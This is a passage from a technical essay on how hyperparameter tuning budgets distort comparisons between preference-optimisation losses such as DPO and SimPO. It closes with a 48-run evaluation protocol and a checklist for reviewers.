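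Neither estimator can make up for a small search. Lourie and colleagues took one sample of 25 runs for each of two classifiers, and the second classifier overtook the first after 13 runs according to one estimator and after 20 according to the other. In another sample of 25, it never overtook the first. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores many times, is the usual way to measure such uncertainty, but it fails here because the resamples never contain a score higher than the best one observed. In Tang and colleagues' simulations with 50 runs, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20.

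Lourie and colleagues developed confidence bands that do have the stated coverage. They found that bounding the first k points of the curve at 80% confidence takes about 6.25 × k runs. A search of 12 runs can therefore bound the curve only up to a budget of about two runs, and bounding it up to 12 would take 75. This ratio depends on the number of runs, not the model, so it should hold for preference-optimisation losses if the runs are independent random draws.

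### How optimiser researchers set the budget

Prabhu Teja S and colleagues turned the expected best score into a benchmark procedure:

1. Search a very wide range for each optimiser on every task, and keep the configurations that come within 20% of the best result.
2. Fit a probability distribution to the surviving values of each hyperparameter. The same distributions then serve for all tasks.
3. Draw configurations from these distributions and train a model with each one, to build a library of results much larger than the tuning budget.
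4. Pick a number of results from the library equal to the budget, and record the best one.
5. Repeat the fourth step many times and average the best results. The formula with replacement gives this average directly.
6. Do the same for other budgets, and compare the optimisers at each one.

With budgets of up to 16 runs, tuning only Adam's learning rate gave a better average result on all the classification tasks tested than tuning all its hyperparameters. Measuring the budget in training steps instead of runs gave almost the same pattern.

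The calibration in the first two steps is the weak point. It takes many runs, which they leave out of the budget because other people can reuse the distributions. Leaving them out is reasonable for a user with a new task. But they calibrated the distributions on the same benchmark suite used for most of the final comparison, so their results don't show how well the distributions work on unfamiliar tasks.

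Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, compared 15 optimisers on eight tasks at four fixed tuning budgets. The smallest budget was a single run with default settings, and the others were random searches of 25, 50 and 75 runs. For the last 25 runs of the largest budget, they narrowed the search ranges to cover the best fifth of the first 50 runs. This imitates tuning by hand and counts the exploratory runs towards the budget. They tuned with one random seed and then repeated the best configuration with ten seeds.

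Like Choi and colleagues, they treat Adam with only its learning rate tuned and Adam with four hyperparameters tuned as different optimisers. By the same rule, SimPO with γ fixed at half of β and SimPO with a tuned γ would each get its own curve.

Schmidt and colleagues found that no optimiser won on all tasks, and that trying several at their default settings worked about as well as tuning one. They caution that this might not hold for transformers, which current language models use. SimPO did badly in Li's experiments with β set to DPO's usual default, which is another reason for caution when comparing preference-optimisation losses.

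### A precedent with competing loss functions

Lucic and colleagues' study is the closest parallel, because it compares loss functions. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce images and another to distinguish them from real ones. Researchers had proposed many losses for this, each with reported gains. Lucic and colleagues tested seven of them with largely the same network design. For each loss and dataset, they ran 100 random configurations drawn from wide ranges. In a second experiment, they used the results from one dataset to narrow the ranges, then drew 50 configurations from the narrower ranges for each dataset.

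Lucic et al. then resampled the 100 runs to estimate the best score at each tuning budget. A weaker loss with a large budget could beat a stronger loss with a small one. They concluded that nearly all the losses reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that none consistently beats the original GAN loss in its usual form.

Their own table of best results supports the second conclusion better than the first. The scores measure the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. On photographs of celebrities, one newer loss scored 30.0 and the original 55.0, a gap far larger than the variation between random seeds. On handwritten digits, the same newer loss scored 20.3 and the original 6.8. The losses therefore still differed after tuning, but their order depended on the data. SimPO and DPO show a milder version of this pattern in Pan and colleagues' matched search.

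### Measuring how much tuning a method needs

The expected best score describes tuning on one task. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, ask instead how much a method gains from new settings for each task. They first put scores from different tasks on a common scale. Write Γ(e, h) for the scaled score of configuration h on task e, and |E| for the number of tasks. The sensitivity is

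$$\Phi=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\max_h\Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h)$$

Sensitivity is the average score when each task gets its own best configuration, minus the average score of the best single configuration for all tasks. Suppose one configuration scores 1.0 and 0.4 on two tasks, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. Tuning for each task gives an average of 0.95. The best single configuration is the second, which averages 0.75, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

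They applied this to PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and six variants that rescale some of its inputs or targets. Supporters of such variants had claimed that the rescaling made PPO easier to tune. The experiment covered 625 configurations on five simulated robots, with 200 repeats of each. Three variants raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity, and for two of them sensitivity rose by more than the score. Much of the improvement from those two variants therefore required retuning them for each robot.

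A second measure counts the hyperparameters that need retuning for each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. For example, if fixing γ at half of β lowers SimPO's score by less than 5% across many setups, SimPO in practice has no more loss-specific hyperparameters to tune than DPO.

Noise makes the sensitivity measure hard to use on preference-optimisation losses. Suppose a loss has 12 equally good configurations on four setups, and each score has an independent error of 1.4 points. The true sensitivity is zero, but noise adds about 2.3 points to the first term, which takes the best score in each setup. It adds only half as much to the second term, which averages over the four setups. The measured sensitivity is then about 1.1 points, or about 1.6 with 48 configurations, so the loss with the larger grid would look more sensitive even if it wasn't. Adkins and colleagues largely avoided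 this problem by using 200 repeats, which would take too much compute for a language model with 8 billion parameters.

Optimiser researchers use a similar comparison. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) compares the best configuration for each task with a single configuration for all tasks on AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training algorithms. It found that Muon, a newer optimiser, gained much more from separate tuning than a variant of Adam did. The best learning-rate ranges for different tasks often did not overlap.

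### Speedups that shrank under careful tuning

Research on pretraining optimisers shows how much a weak baseline can distort a field's results. Papers on new optimisers had reported that they train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined an AdamW recipe that many of these papers used as their baseline. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters.

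They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned baseline, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage fell to about 1.1 times. Tuning doesn't explain this fall with model size, since the baseline was carefully tuned at the smaller sizes too. Sharing settings between optimisers would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay, which controls how strongly training pulls the weights toward zero, was about 0.6 for one optimiser and 0.1 for AdamW.

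Wen and colleagues tuned each optimiser by coordinate descent. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any improvement, and continued until no single change helped. They aimed to bring every optimiser close to its best attainable result, however many runs that took, so the number of runs was not the same for every optimiser. This measures something different from the expected best result at a fixed budget, and it suits pretraining, where the final run uses far more compute than the search.

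Careful tuning has not settled every ranking. In a separate benchmark, Semenov and colleagues (2025) found that two other optimisers, AdEMAMix and Mars, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat Mars, and did not test AdEMAMix. They attribute most of the disagreement to batch size and some to their own wider search over learning rates.

Careful tuning does not always remove a gain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that a modified Muon had a speedup of 20% to 30% over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. Speedup here is measured by the training data needed to reach the same loss.

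### What carries over to preference optimisation?

The expected-best curve is the easiest to adopt, because researchers can compute it from a grid they have already run. The table gives this curve for SimPO, computed from the three learning rates that Meng and colleagues reported for Llama-3 instruct (with the ArmoRM labels) and for Gemma 2, with the other settings already tuned.

| Learning rates tried | SimPO on Llama-3 instruct (%) | SimPO on Gemma 2 (%) |
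|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.7 | 71.7 |
| 2 | 50.7 | 72.2 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 72.4 |
| DPO's reported score | 48.2 | 67.8 |

On Llama-3, the expected score from trying one of the three rates at random is below DPO's reported result, but the expected best score from two tries is above it. On Gemma 2, the expected score from one try is already higher than DPO's. DPO's reported scores come from a search, so a fair comparison would also need DPO's expected best score at each number of tries.

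Large searches are impractical for comparing preference-optimisation losses. If each configuration took as much compute as in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, 100 runs for each of two losses would take 200 to 400 GPU-days for a single model. Smaller searches are more realistic, but by the ratio that Lourie and colleagues found, the resulting tuning curves would be reliable only for the first few runs.

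Shorter runs could allow a larger search. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), a benchmark of optimisers for another kind of generative model, ran 50 or 100 trials per optimiser at 20% of the full training budget, then retrained each winner in full with three seeds. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments with the 4B model, the ranking after 30% of training identified the best final configuration, which suggests that this approach can work for DPO. But Wen and colleagues found that optimisers can change rank late in training, as the learning rate falls. Short runs may also favour losses and settings that learn quickly. Training several finalists per loss to full length would reduce this risk.

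*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) used an adaptive search, which uses earlier results to choose the next configuration. This finds good settings sooner, but the runs are no longer independent, so the expected-best formulas do not apply. A team that wants a strong final model and a valid curve could start with random runs, compute the curve from those, and then search adaptively.

Coordinate descent, which tunes one hyperparameter at a time, also saves runs. With four values per hyperparameter, a grid over the learning rate and β takes 16 runs, and adding γ raises the total to 64. One round of coordinate descent takes 7 runs for two hyperparameters and 10 for three, so γ adds three runs instead of 48. However, coordinate descent can stop at a poor combination because β and γ interact. Searching over β and the target margin γ/β, instead of β and γ, may help.

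Search ranges calibrated on earlier setups are useful, but they have to be wide. The best β for DPO has varied from 0.003 to 0.05 in the matched searches alone, and Mahadik and colleagues found that good settings for one dataset can be the worst for another. Good configurations make up a smaller share of a wide range, so finding one takes more runs, and the increase is larger for a loss with two uncertain hyperparameters than for a loss with one.

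The right budget also depends on who will use the loss. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes that a method that wins only after a much larger search may still be worthwhile for a very large training run. A company that trains one model for millions of users can afford 48 runs, while a student with one GPU may have to choose a configuration and train once. Losses can fairly be compared at either budget, but researchers should choose how to measure the budget before they know which method wins, as *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) advises.

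## What should a paper run and report before it claims a better loss?

Before claiming a better loss, a paper should tune each loss over its own hyperparameter ranges and test the new loss without its extra hyperparameter. It should then score the chosen models on prompts and seeds that were not used to choose them. For one model and one dataset, 48 training runs are enough for this, but they can reliably detect only differences of a few points or more.

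### Seven steps

1. Tune the learning rate and β for every loss, and search the two together. Otherwise one loss may run at settings that suit another, as KTO did when Lahlou and colleagues gave it DPO's learning rate. Mahadik and colleagues advise treating a published configuration as the starting point for a small new search, not as a default.
2. Widen any range whose best value lies at its edge, because the range may stop short of the good region. An edge value doesn't prove this. If β made no difference, the best of three values would still lie at an edge two times in three. One or two runs beyond the edge show whether scores keep rising.
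3. Include the neutral value of the extra hyperparameter, and retune the learning rate and β there. A new hyperparameter can make up for a poor β, and this comparison shows how much it adds beyond that.
4. Give the baseline the same freedom. If the new loss has a margin that adapts to each pair, train DPO with a constant margin too. If it averages over response length, do the same in DPO. This shows whether the new idea matters or whether any margin would have helped, and it makes the searches more equal.
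5. Choose configurations on one set of prompts and report scores on another. This removes luck with the prompts from the reported score.
6. Retrain the chosen configurations with new seeds, and report the average of the new runs without the run that won the search. The winning run may have had a lucky seed, and new prompts can't correct for that.
7. Publish every configuration tried, including failed runs and early trials. Readers can then calculate the expected best score at different budgets. Mahadik and colleagues released the scores and training times of their checkpoints, though not the models, which needed too much storage.

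The fifth step works better with many selection prompts. With 500 prompts and simple win-or-lose verdicts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points. Suppose eight configurations differ in true quality by a standard deviation of 2 points, and their measurement errors are independent. Picking the configuration with the highest score then gains 1.9 points of true quality over the average configuration. Using 2,000 prompts requires no extra training and raises the gain to 2.5 points, while perfect measurement would raise it to 2.8.

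Mahadik and colleagues also recommend using several chat benchmarks together to choose a chat model, then testing the model on benchmarks with fixed answers to see whether it has lost other abilities.

### A plan for 48 runs

Suppose a team compares SimPO with DPO. Steps 3 and 4 require it to test each loss with and without a constant margin γ, which makes four variants. Each variant gets 12 runs.

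| | DPO | DPO with a margin | SimPO, γ = 0 | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters to search | learning rate, β | learning rate, β, γ | learning rate, β | learning rate, β, γ/β |
| Random search | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Runs beyond an edge, or near the best configuration | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| New seeds for the chosen configuration | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Reasonable starting ranges are 3e-7 to 4e-6 for the learning rate, 0.001 to 0.1 for DPO's β, 0.5 to 10 for SimPO's β and 0.1 to 1 for γ/β. These ranges contain most of the best values found in earlier comparisons for chat models of this size. The team should draw values on a logarithmic scale, so that 0.001 to 0.01 gets as many draws as 0.01 to 0.1.

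The difference between SimPO and plain DPO is the main result. The difference between SimPO with and without its margin shows what the margin contributes. If a margin helps DPO just as much, SimPO's remaining lead must come from length averaging or from dropping the reference model. The team can also compare the better variant of each loss, since each loss still gets 16 search runs.

Searching with 8 runs per variant instead of 12 lowers the expected best score of all four variants equally, by only 0.2 standard deviations. The 16 runs saved are enough for the new seeds.

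With four seeds per variant, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.4 times the standard deviation between seeds, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. That is 2.4 points if the standard deviation is 1 point, and 5.5 points if it is 2.3 points, as Li found for DPO on grade-school mathematics. These figures exclude noise from the choice of prompts, because all the seeds answer the same ones. If the team cares only about the headline result, it could use all 16 seed runs on SimPO and plain DPO, eight each, which would lower the detectable difference to 1.5 standard deviations.

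The plan could therefore confirm a lead as large as SimPO's 9.9 points over DPO on the Qwen 2.5 7B base model, but not the 0.8-point lead on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Quality against distance from the starting model

Two well-tuned models can differ in how far they have moved from the reference model, and win rates alone don't show this. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, researchers let the trained model answer a set of prompts and average the log-ratio ρ over its answers:

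$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

A smaller β usually lets a DPO model move further from the reference model, so training with several values of β gives a curve of quality against KL. Suppose DPO has a win rate of 24% at a KL of 10 with β = 0.1, and 31% at a KL of 40 with β = 0.01. A new loss reaches 30% at a KL of 40. It is 6 points ahead of DPO at β = 0.1, but 1 point behind DPO at the same KL. Comparing it only with DPO at β = 0.1 would credit the new loss with a gain that DPO can also get from a lower β.

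Rafailov and colleagues made this comparison in the original DPO paper. They trained GPT-2-large to complete film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They ran DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and PPO, the main baseline, with four KL targets. They did 22 runs across all methods and measured average reward and KL after every 100 training steps.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that a slightly higher reward isn't necessarily better if it comes with a much higher KL. In their comparison, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO trained on the classifier's true reward, which DPO never received directly. They had tuned further hyperparameters of PPO to improve it, so extra tuning is unlikely to explain DPO's lead.

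The experiment depends on knowing the true reward. For chat models, a win rate scored by a judge has to replace it, despite the judge's biases. Gorbatovski and colleagues drew such curves for their eight losses, using the length-controlled win rate and the best learning rate at each β. For some losses on the 3B model, they added extreme values of β to reach the ends of the curve. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses reached higher win rates than the pointwise ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The curves for ORPO and ASFT don't start near a KL of zero even at high β, because neither loss constrains the model to stay close to the reference model. Losses can be compared at equal KL only where their curves cover the same KL range.

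*Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a related plot for DPO and SimPO, with and without an added penalty. Each point is a model trained with one set of hyperparameters, and the horizontal axis shows the log-likelihood of the preferred responses instead of KL. As training lowers this likelihood, the win rate first rises and then falls. Plotting all the configurations shows whether a change to the loss improves most of them or only the best one.

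A larger search can still make a loss look better on these curves, because the upper edge of a cloud of noisy points rises as researchers add points. Each loss therefore needs a similar number of points. A paper should also report answer length alongside KL, because KL adds up over tokens. At 0.05 per token, a 400-token answer has a KL of 20 and a 300-token answer has a KL of 15.

### A recent paper that follows part of the protocol

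Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, included several of these controls. They trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people also recorded how strongly they preferred the better response, on a scale k from 1 to 3. Their loss, UNM-DPO, uses a margin proportional to k and divides the result by a scale q:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l)-\tau k}{q}\right)$$

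A small network predicts a value of q between 0.5 and 2 from the prompt, on the idea that people's preferences are less certain for some prompts than for others. Setting q = 1 for every prompt reduces the loss to DPO with a margin that depends only on k, and also setting τ = 0 reduces it to plain DPO. Khorasani and colleagues trained the q = 1 version as a baseline and called it fixed-margin DPO. They also developed a length-averaged UNM-DPO and tested it with q = 1 too.

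The table shows how often each version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct beat the DPO version on 800 prompts, with a reward model as judge and ties counted as half a win.

| Loss | Wins against DPO (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed-margin DPO (q = 1) | 54.8 |
| UNM-DPO (learned q) | 55.8 |
| Length-averaged UNM-DPO with q = 1 | 56.6 |
| SimPO | 58.9 |
| Length-averaged UNM-DPO (learned q) | 65.3 |

In the second row, fixed-margin DPO gets 4.8 of the 5.8 points by which UNM-DPO beats an even split. Without that baseline, the whole advantage would look like the benefit of learning q. With length averaging, learning q adds 8.7 points, and the learned version won 57.7% of direct comparisons with the q = 1 version. On a 1-billion-parameter model, the fixed margin barely helped (50.6%), while UNM-DPO reached 55.9%. These comparisons don't include DPO with length averaging and no margin, which would be a useful control.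 SimPO is the closest substitute, and it beat DPO more often than the length-averaged version with q = 1 did.

Khorasani and colleagues used separate prompts for each stage, with 500 for tuning, 400 for comparing variants and 800 for confirmation. The length-averaged loss won 68.0% of comparisons on the 400 prompts and 65.3% on the 800, a drop of 2.7 points. Seven of the eight baselines also did worse on the 800 prompts, by 2.7 points on average. All the losses were compared against the same DPO answers, so the drop probably occurred because DPO's answers were relatively weak on the 400 prompts, rather than because luck had helped the length-averaged loss to be chosen.

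They state that their confidence intervals are "unadjusted for selection or multiple comparisons". The intervals also leave out variation from retraining, because each loss was trained with only one seed. Suppose retraining either of two models changed the win rate between them with a standard deviation of 2 points. The interval for UNM-DPO's 55.8% would then widen from about 52–59% to 49–62%, which includes 50%. The 65.3% result would still be clearly above 50%.

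The losses were tuned less evenly than they were evaluated. The listed search covers nine configurations for the UNM losses and eight for SimPO, but none for DPO, which used β = 0.05 and a learning rate of 1e-6. The paper acknowledges that it did not run an exhaustive new search for the baselines. A weak DPO model would inflate every number in the table, though it wouldn't change the order of the losses much.

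One baseline clearly had bad settings. β-DPO won only 8.7% of comparisons with DPO, and its answers were more than twice as long. The search for its adaptation coefficient α tried 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and selected the lowest. β-DPO is the same as DPO when α = 0 and its filter for outlying pairs is off, so it would have scored 50% with those settings. Widening the search range and including those settings would have exposed the problem.

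The new loss also took more compute. To fit q for the 8B model, Khorasani and colleagues first trained five auxiliary models for a total of 1,133 updates, compared with 150 for the final model. Those 1,133 updates would have been enough for seven more DPO runs. They report this extra compute but don't include a baseline that matches it.

Pre-DPO trains a model twice, so Pan and colleagues gave their ordinary DPO baseline a second pass over the data to match the compute. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the second pass lowered DPO's length-controlled win rate from 36.3% to 35.2%, while Pre-DPO reached 39.3%. Extra training alone therefore doesn't explain Pre-DPO's gain.

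### Reducing the cost

Many research groups will object that 48 runs take too much compute. In Mahadik and colleagues' study, nine DPO runs for Qwen3-8B on UltraFeedback took 169 H100 GPU-hours, so 48 would take about 900, or just under five days on eight GPUs. On the larger Dolci dataset, 48 runs would take about 5,000 GPU-hours. These figures exclude evaluation, which made up 29% of the compute in their study.

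Stopping weak configurations early saves compute. Mahadik and colleagues found that rankings become informative after 20% to 30% of training. At 30%, the rank correlation with the final order on Dolci was between 0.85 and 0.90 for the three smaller models, 0.76 at 8B and 0.63 at 14B.

In the 48-run plan, the team could train the six random configurations of each variant to 30% and finish only the best three, which would save 2.1 runs per variant, or about eight in total. Larger searches save more. When Mahadik and colleagues simulated such searches, they dropped about half of the remaining configurations after 400, 800 and 1,600 of 2,031 updates. On that schedule, 16 configurations take as much training as 6.7 full runs.

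Early rankings are sometimes wrong. If scores are roughly normal and the ranking at 30% of training has a rank correlation of 0.63 with the final ranking, the configuration that finishes best of six would be in the worse half at that point about 15% of the time. With a correlation of 0.85, the figure is about 5%. The correlation also depends on when the early ranking is taken. On UltraFeedback, the correlation between early and final chat rankings for the 1.7B model was only 0.08 after 20% of training, but 0.72 after 30%. Mahadik and colleagues therefore advise against a universal stopping point.

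Losses other than DPO may learn more slowly at first, so the team should compare configurations only within the same variant when deciding which to stop. Each partial run should follow the learning-rate schedule of a full run, as theirs did, because a shorter schedule could change the ranking. Their compute savings also exclude the evaluation that every early check requires.

### When unequal tuning is acceptable

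A paper doesn't always need to search the same number of configurations for each loss. An imbalance does no harm if the loss with the smaller search wins. It also matters little if the winner leads by 10 points, since searching 48 configurations instead of 12 probably adds only one or two points.

Researchers can also skip values that their own results rule out. Gorbatovski and colleagues left the lowest learning rate, 3e-7, out of the DPO and IPO searches on Llama because scores had fallen steadily as the rate dropped from 1e-6 to 5e-7. This was reasonable for Llama, but the trend didn't hold on Mistral 7B, where 3e-7 was the best rate for both losses.

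A paper that makes a claim about the best result a loss can reach can tune each loss until further tuning stops helping, even if one loss needs more runs. A paper that claims a loss works without tuning should run it once with its published settings on a new model and dataset, and compare it with DPO at DPO's own published settings. Neither result supports the other claim. In both cases, the paper should state how many runs each loss had.

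### A checklist for readers and reviewers

- Count the configurations for each loss, including learning rates and any trial runs the paper mentions. If the new loss had several times as many, a lead of one or two points means little.
- Check whether DPO's best β and learning rate lie inside their ranges. If the paper doesn't give them, it hasn't shown that the baseline was well tuned.
- Look for a result with the extra hyperparameter at its neutral value, after a new search over the other settings.
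- Look for a version of DPO with the same added freedom, such as a constant margin or length averaging.
- Find out which prompts guided the choice of configuration. If the paper doesn't say, assume that they were the ones in the results table.
- Check whether the error bars include retraining with new seeds or only the choice of prompts.
- Compare KL and answer length as well as win rates.
- Check whether the baseline scores come from new runs or from an earlier paper.
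- Add up the compute for auxiliary models and repeated training, and see whether the baseline had as much.
- Ask for the scores of all configurations if the paper gives only the best one.
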